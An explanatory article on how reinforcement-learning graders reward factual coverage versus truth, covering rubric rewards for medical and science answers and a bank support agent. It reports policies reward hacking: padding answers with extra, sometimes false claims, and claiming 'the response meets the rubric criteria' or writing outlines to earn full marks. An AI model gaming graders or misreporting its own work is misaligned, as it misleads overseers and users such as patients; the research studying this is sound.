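# Rewarding what a response asserts versus whether what it asserts is true

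## What a grader can check in a text

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training a language model, usually a late one, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, the scoring program is the grader, and the score is the reward. In mathematics and programming the grader can be simple, because it only has to check whether an answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. Questions about medicine or history require whole paragraphs, and no simple program can tell a good paragraph from a bad one. Developers therefore often use another language model as the grader and have it check something narrower than overall quality.

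Some graders check whether an answer includes specific statements. Others check whether a document or web search supports what the answer states. Language models hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact. A policy rewarded only for including the required statements can therefore earn full reward for an answer that also contains false ones.

### From a score to a changed model

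Much of the recent work on such rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt; Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used sixteen. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's own score:

advantage of answer *i* = reward of answer *i* − average reward of the group

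A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the subtraction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage only compares an answer with the others for the same prompt. A mediocre answer therefore becomes more likely if the others in its group are worse, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

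The algorithm's only information about an answer's merits is the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this precise for graders that only accept or reject. The training objective depends only on how often the grader accepts, so it treats correct answers and accepted wrong answers the same. The paper calls these wrong answers "hacks". Reward hacking is the broader term for raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

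A second term in the objective usually holds the policy near its starting point. Training maximises the average of

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. This is the KL penalty. Under it the best attainable policy reweights the answers the starting model could already give, in favour of those that score well. Some recipes leave the penalty out; *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for simplicity and to save memory. Nothing in the objective then pulls the policy back towards the model it came from.

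### Four relations between a text and the world

Many graders test for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *LongRecall* (2025), a method for scoring long answers against a list of reference facts, shows how strict this test is with the example of who directed the film *Inception*. An answer that says Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film entails the reference fact. Saying that he is a filmmaker or that he directed *Tenet* does not, although both statements are about the right person.

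A grader might check whether a response entails a claim on a prepared list, or whether a source, such as a document that came with the question, entails the response. It might also check whether the response is true, or whether the model believes what the response states. A coverage reward favors responses that state the claims or points on a list, and a source-entailment reward favors responses that a given document entails. A retrieval-verified reward approximates a check for truth by searching for documents and comparing the response with them. Hybrid rewards combine a factual check with some measure of coverage, relevance or quality.

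Each relation can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the list's only claim is that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. The source is a web page that misprints the release year as 2012 and names no director. The film came out in 2010, and the model gives that year when asked directly.

| Response | Response entails the listed claim | Source entails the response | Response is true | Model believes it |
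|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nolan directed *Inception*, which came out in 1995." | yes | no | no | no |
| "*Inception* came out in 2012." | no | yes | no | no |
| "*Inception* runs for 148 minutes." (a lucky guess) | no | no | yes | no |
| "Hans Zimmer won an Oscar for *Inception*." (a mistake the model makes consistently) | no | no | no | yes |

What an entailment test measures depends on its direction. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that uses the same entailment model in both directions. For open-ended questions, the model measures what the response covers by checking whether it entails three short claims taken from a reference answer. For citations, the model checks whether the cited passages entail each sentence of the response, which measures what the sources support.

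The direction of entailment also determines how a response's length affects its reward. A response that entails a listed claim still entails it after the policy adds more text, so logically, extra sentences can raise coverage but never lower it. A source entails a response only if it entails every part, so each new sentence is another chance to fail. Used alone, a coverage reward therefore favours saying more, while a source-entailment reward favours saying less or copying the source. Gao and colleagues tested copying on their own benchmark. Using the top retrieved passage, or just its first two sentences, as the answer produced almost perfect citation scores, but the two-sentence version did badly on coverage and the full passage read unnaturally.

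Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned both tests into rewards. The policy gained 0.2 for each listed item present in the response and lost 0.2 for each missing one. It also received a matching bonus or penalty for each sentence, depending on whether the cited passages entailed it. They called the first reward "correctness", a common but slightly misleading name, since the score counts right items but not wrong ones.

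Entailment models, which typically label a pair of texts as entailed, contradicted or neutral, also make mistakes. Their labels depend heavily on how much context they receive. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the model labeled the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" as neutral towards a claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, because only the preceding sentence showed what "it" referred to.

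Truth is harder to check because a grader has no direct access to it. In practice, a retrieval-verified reward again tests the relation between a source and the response, with a search engine choosing the source. If the page it returns contains a mistake, the mistake affects the reward.

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. To measure belief, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, provided that the model answers consistently, and counts a lie when the model asserts something else under pressure. A model can therefore be honest without being accurate, and vice versa. Across 27 models of different sizes, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87),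 while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text discards much information. The usual remedy is to split the text into single claims that can be checked independently, and to look for evidence on each.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They had models write biographies, broke each biography into short facts, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. The split was necessary: a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. The score is factual precision:

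factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

Human annotators gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT a score of 58% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71%. Min and colleagues chose "supported" over "true" because sources conflict and a reader has to trust a particular one. But an unsupported fact can still be true. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined, seven were counted as errors only because Wikipedia would presumably have mentioned them if they were true, and in one more case Wikipedia itself was wrong.

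Biographies are unusually dense in facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to ordinary answers, which also contain advice, opinions and figures of speech. Their method, usually written VeriScore, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts only claims that evidence could settle.
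2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results.
3. A language model compares the claim with those results. The possible labels are supported, contradicted and inconclusive.

Human annotators who applied the labels to 320 claims found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category. A grader that penalises every unsupported claim would have marked down 144 of the 320, many of them perhaps true but obscure, while one that penalises only contradictions would have marked down 9. Two studies can both report a "hallucination rate" but differ in whether they count inconclusive claims.

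Precision also doesn't measure how much a response says. A response with one correct fact gets the same perfect score as a response with fifty, and as Chen and colleagues point out, it is much easier to produce. VeriScore therefore adds a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K and capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in the tested models' responses in that domain. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, now with GPT-5 as the checking model.

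### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks when, and in which field, Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. The right answer is 1911, in chemistry. The grader's list holds those two claims with equal weight, and the policy writes four answers:

- A: "She won it in 1911, in chemistry. She shared it with her husband Pierre, it honoured the discovery of X-rays, and she received it in Oslo."
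- B: "She won it in 1911, in chemistry."
- C: "It was in chemistry. I don't know the year."
- D: "It was in chemistry. She won it in 1911. She won it in 1908."

All three additions in A are false. Curie won the prize alone, for discovering radium and polonium, and received it in Stockholm.

Coverage is the weighted share of listed claims that the answer states. Factual precision is the share of the answer's own claims that the evidence supports. The third score is an all-or-nothing error check like the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). It is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. The figures in brackets are the GRPO advantages, in the version that only subtracts the group's average.

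| Answer | Coverage | Factual precision | All-or-nothing error check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both claims, three false details | 1 (+0.13) | 0.4 (−0.37) | 0 (−0.5) |
| B: both claims only | 1 (+0.13) | 1 (+0.23) | 1 (+0.5) |
| C: chemistry, year unknown | 0.5 (−0.38) | 1 (+0.23) | 1 (+0.5) |
| D: chemistry, 1911 and 1908 | 1 (+0.13) | 0.67 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.5) |

Under the coverage reward, only C loses weight, though it contains no falsehood and admits a gap. Answer A, which contains three invented claims, gains exactly as much as B. A policy that wrote "chemistry, 1908" would also have scored 0.5, so a wrong guess scores no lower than C's abstention, and a guess that might be right scores higher on average.

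The other two scores put A and D below the group average but rate B and C equally, so they don't reward the policy for knowing the year. Combining precision with recall separates B from C. VeriScore's formula with K set to 2 gives B a score of 1, D 0.8, C 0.67 and A 0.57. Surprisingly, D, which asserts two incompatible years, scores higher than C, which admits ignorance.

No score in the table depends on what the model believes. B earns full marks whether the policy recalled the year or guessed it.

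### How a falsehood earns a coverage reward

In Answer A, the simplest case, false claims don't lower the score because they are not on the list. Rubric-based training grades a response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Ryu and colleagues point out that the standard reward penalises incorrect content only if a criterion covers it. A rubric can include a general item against errors, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from medical rubrics and found that items requiring the grader to verify correctness carried 3.6% of the total weight. A general item is also pass-or-fail, so after one false statement fails it, further false statements add no penalty under that item.

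Answer D instead states rival answers together. The grader gives credit because the listed year is there, and it treats the wrong year as just one more unlisted claim. This is even easier with a crude grader. For one of their datasets, Gao and colleagues measure recall by checking whether the right short answer appears in the response as an exact string of characters, and "1911 or 1908" would pass that check. A strict entailment test would reject "1911 or 1908", because it does not entail "1911", but would accept D, which asserts both years.

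D contradicts itself, because a single prize cannot date from two different years. In classical logic a contradiction entails every claim, so D entails that Curie won her second prize in 1911, that she won it in 1950, and that she won it for literature. A coverage reward defined by logical entailment alone would give a contradiction full marks for any list of claims. This matters less in practice, because a language model acting as grader judges what a text conveys rather than constructing proofs, but the definition of entailment still needs a separate requirement of consistency.

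Sometimes the criterion is too loose. Mahmoud and colleagues quote a presence-based criterion, one that a response meets by containing something, which requires only that the response "discusses treatment options" for a condition. A discussion of useless treatments would meet it. Tighter wording helps only if the grader enforces it. They also collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader marked a criterion as met and none of three stronger models did. In 21% of these cases, the grader had matched the response to the criterion's general topic rather than its specific claim.

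Finally, the list may be wrong, in which case responses are rewarded for repeating its errors. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, took their lists from replies that human staff had written to customers. They checked 8,680 factual claims from those replies against the company's documentation and records and could fully verify 74.8%. Many of the remaining claims may well have been true, since about half of the unresolved ones concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. But a policy without access to those records can only learn to make such claims without checking them.

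A coverage reward still favours the true value when the list is correct and specific and the answer commits to one value. For example, "chemistry, 1911" scores 1 and "chemistry, 1908" scores 0.5. Many real criteria are this specific. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, 49% of the weight was on particular assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Training on the rubrics raised the share of these criteria that the policy's answers satisfied from 21% to 34%. Where the rubric was right, the model added true and relevant statements that it had previously left out. These figures don't cover the other sentences in the same answers.

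## Medical and science rubrics that reward stating the required points

Rubrics have become a standard way to train language models on questions that have no single checkable answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied them to medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. For every prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels stood for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A Pitfall criterion names an error to avoid, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and avoiding the error adds to the score. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, graded the policy's responses. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that it marked as met:

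reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. The policy trained on these scores did best. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores from a grader without a rubric.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its criteria carry positive or negative points, and a response's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) reproduces some criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture earn 9 points, and advice to text less and call more earns 6. A response loses 5 points for not advising the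 user to seek professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. If these were the whole rubric, a response with only the posture advice would score (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.27. A response with all three pieces of advice would score 1, even if it also falsely claimed that neck strain causes cataracts, because even the criterion with negative points depends only on whether the response includes certain advice.

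GPT-4o-mini also did the HealthBench scoring for Gunjal and colleagues, so some of the 31% gain could come from the policy learning which flaws that grader misses. The gain was at most 7% on their other test, GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark that is less exposed to this problem because its answers are known. They also trained a policy on one fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts, including "response contains correct information". It did worse than the policies trained with a rubric for each prompt, because the generic criteria missed what each question required.

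### Credit for points the answer does not make

Mahmoud and colleagues used separate models to give the reward and to evaluate the result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak grader to give the reward and another used a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the responses. The weak grader was again GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

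Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so late in training most of what it newly rewarded was missing from the responses. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures cover only new credit, not a response's whole score. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

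The grader's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The mistakes could then look like this:

- The grader accepts part of a compound criterion (36% of cases). The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution.
- The grader fills in something that the answer leaves unsaid (35%). The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the grader infers the rest.
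- The grader matches too loosely (29%). The answer says only that blood volume changes in pregnancy.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

On HealthBench, scored by a separate model, the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. The weak grader's own scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

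Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect the answers it writes, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

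*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests graders more directly by deleting the content that earned credit. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had been judged to meet a criterion, removing everything the criterion required and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the two graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of those cases, respectively. Fan and Yoon call credit for missing content "Vacuous Credit". Under GRPO, one instance of it can turn an answer's advantage from negative to positive, so that training reinforces the omission.

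Policies can also learn to claim that their answers meet the rubric. Wang and colleagues found this with a common two-stage recipe, in which a policy first learns to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view, then undergoes reinforcement learning against rubric scores. On science prompts, the policy increasingly described the merits of its own answers. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks. It gave 0.648 to an answer from a differently trained policy that actually wrote out formulas.

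By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses for this kind of language. Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged responses with the same grader, but instructed it to quote its evidence and not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In another run, the policy wrote outlines instead of answers. When asked about solid-state drives, it wrote instructions to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the performance implications, but did neither. The response received 30 out of 30 points.

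Here the false statement itself earned credit, whereas the false details in the Marie Curie example only went unpenalised. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit began with the larger model, which was told to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and that reinforcement learning then amplified it. Their alternative first stage trains the policy to match the larger model's word probabilities on answers the policy writes itself. After that stage and the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

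Neither result provides much evidence about accuracy. For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which lists "ordinary mistakes, hallucinations" among the things not to penalise. With this prompt, the judge detects missing answers, but a wrong derivation could still pass.

### Correct grading and worse answers

A better grader reduces undeserved credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a second failure that it doesn't fix. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models who did not see the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

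The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change for the same policy on HealthBench's prompts.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
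| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the factual scale, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 means roughly one more error per answer. All three judges recorded a decline. The overall preference is harder to interpret because the judges were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. Without that instruction, a judge might have rated the trained model higher.

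Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the result to the rubrics' content. In their sample of medical rubrics, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which concern errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be misleading or subtly false.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an extreme example from the same collection, a rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Of its 16 criteria, one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires two synonymous names for the condition to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two others reward a brief answer that keeps to the age range. None tests whether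 everything else in the answer is true.

Training with these weights had the expected effect. The policy's score on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose. They then compared answers to the same prompt across training to control for differences in prompt difficulty. Answers that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of +0.44) and more incorrect claims (+0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was essentially unrelated to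 the number of criteria met (−0.01).

So the policy seems to have met more criteria by saying more, and the additional claims were wrong about as often as usual. Whether this counts as more hallucination depends on the measure, because factual precision could stay the same while a patient reading the longer answer encounters more false statements. These data don't show that the coverage reward made individual claims less reliable.

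The evidence for the explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. Rubric scores, length and errors all changed over the same training, and the researchers did not retrain with a different balance of criteria to see whether the errors went away. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel consists of models, and on a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as the strong grader did, with scores of roughly 80 out of 100 on a combined measure of agreement. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may therefore have been deserved.

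Judges without a rubric can also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained other models on rubrics and asked two judges to compare their answers with the untrained model's. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred them in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The medical finding has therefore held across different models and judges, while the science finding depends on the judge.

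### Whether better rubrics are enough

If the problem is that rubrics omit too much, the obvious fix is to improve them. Some developers change the criteria during training, as with the medical model Baichuan-M3. Four papers from August to October 2026 describe other fixes, only some of which check whether the answer is true.

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric itself unchanged, but at each training step their method randomly drops about 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria and scores every answer in the group on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. A variant drops similarly worded criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in place could still reward the same phrase.

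A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tracked quality by applying the benchmarks' own rubrics. When the medical policy was trained without dropping any criteria, its score from this judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, even as the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, mainly by slowing the decline. In science, the run without dropping peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have beaten either run's late average, but finding that peak requires the stronger judge. Nearly all the results come from single runs.

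Randomly dropping criteria doesn't check truth, because a false statement that no criterion covers doesn't affect the score whichever criteria remain. Yang and colleagues also show that, before GRPO rescales the advantages, dropping only multiplies each answer's average advantage by a constant. It does change the noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Their evaluation would miss much of the second failure because the stronger judge also graded by rubric.

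The next repair changes how the criteria add up. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum is the weak point, since a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting easier points. In one of its examples, the advice to call an ambulance first appears more than 2,000 characters into the answer. The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of assessing a patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

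reward = total weight of the groups in which every criterion holds ÷ total weight of all groups

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

The paper tested the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both edits could score higher than the original. Under ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2.

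The paper trained Qwen3-4B and then measured its coverage and "appropriateness", meaning whether a response makes the right decision for the user. It used HealthBench's ordinary criteria for coverage and a separate set of physician-written criteria, held out from training, for appropriateness.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
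| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The paper uses these results to dispute Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. With the wording of the criteria fixed, grouping them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none, so aggregation clearly matters. But two thirds of the loss remained, and ProRubric still finished well below the untrained model, so missing criteria could easily be a second cause. The two papers also measured different things. Appropriateness can fall because an answer makes good advice hard to find, without any increase in false statements. A plain overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried in 2025, did as well as ProRubric here.

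ProRubric does not verify the answer's claims either. A failure clause may happen to describe a factual error, but the method does not check statements outside the rubric. It still adds up points across groups, so extra material can still raise the score. ProRubric's answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model's.

Fan and Yoon come closer to a truth check. For each criterion, their grader gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three. If an answer states the wrong sample size for a study, for example, it contains the requested kind of information but doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires the correct number. A further score covers the whole answer:

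rubric reward = min(rubric score, support for the answer's claims as a whole) × (1 + quality) ÷ 2

Quality is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a rubric score of 0.9, perfect quality and a support score of 0.5 would receive 0.5. False statements can therefore lower the reward even if no criterion mentions them. Neither random dropping nor joint criteria has this effect.

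The meaning of "support" depends on the task. For questions about a research abstract, the grader can compare the answer with the abstract. HealthBench conversations don't come with a source document, so the grader has to rely on the conversation and its own medical knowledge, and it would accept a false claim if that knowledge contained the same error.

The measured effect was small. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary rubric training and 13.02 with MetaRubric. Removing the content and support checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. The rest of the method rewrites vague criteria, adjusts their weights and rewards responses that a small model can use to answer factual questions. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.28 without any of these additions. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration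 once, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

Ryu and colleagues make correctness a separate part of the reward. Their method, FORK, splits an answer into sentences, asks a grader whether each is factually correct, and matches them to the rubric to find which are necessary. Precision here means the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, which is stricter than factual precision. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage.

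Answer A about Marie Curie had full coverage, even with its sentence of three invented details. Under FORK with equal weights, only one of its two sentences counts, so its precision is 0.5 and its reward is 0.67. Answer B, which has no invented details, still gets a reward of 1.

Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, and the same instructions for judging without a rubric. GPT-5.4, as the judge, preferred the policy trained on ordinary rubric coverage to the original model on only 10.6% of prompts, but preferred the policy trained with FORK on 68.0%. On HealthBench, the rates were 22.1% and 74.1%. Coverage was about the same with FORK as with the ordinary reward, and answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. FORK also achieved higher precision than two simpler repairs. One added general criteria for correctness and necessity to each rubric,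 and the other gave more weight to the absence-based criteria already there.

Unlike the earlier correlations, this is a controlled experiment, and it supports the view that a coverage reward needs a penalty for what else the answer says. It doesn't isolate the effect of truth, because FORK penalises unnecessary sentences as well as false ones and the judge's instructions favour short, accurate answers. The factual check is also fairly coarse. A sentence with three false details is penalised no more than a sentence with one, and the grader decides what is false without looking anything up.

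## A customer-support agent trained on what human operators said

Companies with a support desk can take the points for a coverage reward from replies their staff have already written to customers. Stoianov and colleagues used such replies to train an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. They trained the same model with a coverage reward, a reward for factual precision, and combinations of the two, so the results are directly comparable.

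The policy is Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. It can call tools that look up the customer's applications and bonuses or search the company's documents. It then answers, asks the customer a question, hands the conversation to a human operator, or returns it to general support.

### Why a correct reply can be a bad target

Suppose an operator reads a date in an internal system that the agent can't open, and tells a customer that her bonus will arrive on Friday. The reply is correct, but nothing the agent can retrieve supports the date. If "the bonus will arrive on Friday" goes on the list of claims the agent should cover, the reward favours guessing a date, as it favoured guessing the year of Marie Curie's prize.

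In research on robots and game-playing agents, the underlying problem is called the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which a player chooses from a row of doors. In a four-door version, one door needs a code and earns the player 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose the player 2 points each, and the good door changes every round. A teacher who knows where the good door is always opens it. A student without that knowledge can only copy the teacher by choosing among the three at random, and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. The student would do better to learn the code, which the teacher never uses.

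Something similar happens when language models imitate better-informed writers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without a search tool. Factual precision was 55.4% with search and 39.1% without. But a model trained to imitate the biographies written with search scored 35.7%, while one trained on those written without it scored 37.9%. The gap was much larger with preference training. Training the model to prefer biographies written with search to its own unaided ones lowered precision to 23.5%, whereas training it to prefer the more accurate of its unaided biographies raised precision to 41.6%.

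*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by varying how many of the claims in the training answers the untrained model could already recall. The prompts and the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same. When the model could recall all the claims, evidence supported 51.8% of what it later wrote in biographies. The figure was 39.5% when it could recall half of them and 39.1% when it could recall none, so training on half unfamiliar claims lowered the figure almost as much as training on only unfamiliar ones. The model trained only on claims it could recall also refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, and made fewer supported claims in total.

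These experiments used imitation or preference training. GRPO can only reinforce statements that the policy itself produces, so it can't teach a date that the policy never writes, though it can still reinforce a lucky guess.

Stoianov and colleagues wanted to find out how many operator claims the support agent could have known, so they used a checking agent built on GPT-5.2 to look for each one in the company's documents and the customer's records. These sources did not fully support roughly 2,190 claims, a quarter of the total. Of those claims, about 1,130 depended on missing or unclear customer data, 580 on general rules absent from the documents, and 480 on procedures, such as whether customer support can reconsider a decision.

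They had tuned the checker to report too many gaps rather than too few. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of the gaps it reported were real. If those rates held for all the replies, about 18% of the claims lacked support, rather than the 25% it flagged. Operator mistakes seem to explain few of these unsupported claims, since manual review found such mistakes in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

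The company also learned from the unverified claims what its documents lacked. In one case, an operator had mentioned a 96-hour wait for a status update. No document contained this rule, so an editor added it. The verified claims became the targets for the coverage reward.

### The same agent under five rewards

For each conversation, the policy wrote eight replies. GPT-5.5 scored their factual precision (*p*) against the evidence that the agent had retrieved in that conversation, and their coverage (*c*) of the operator's claims. The combined reward was the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score:

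F1 = 2*pc* ÷ (*p* + *c*)

The researchers tested the resulting agents on 500 conversations that the company's previous bot had passed to operators. GPT-5.5 flagged answers that made an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. The researchers call the share of flagged answers the "hallucination rate". This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes answers with true statements the agent had no evidence for, or well-supported statements it was not allowed to disclose. A second measure, intent match, is the share of replies that address what the customer needs, whether or not their factual claims are supported.

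| Training reward | Flagged answers | Intent match |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F1, verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |

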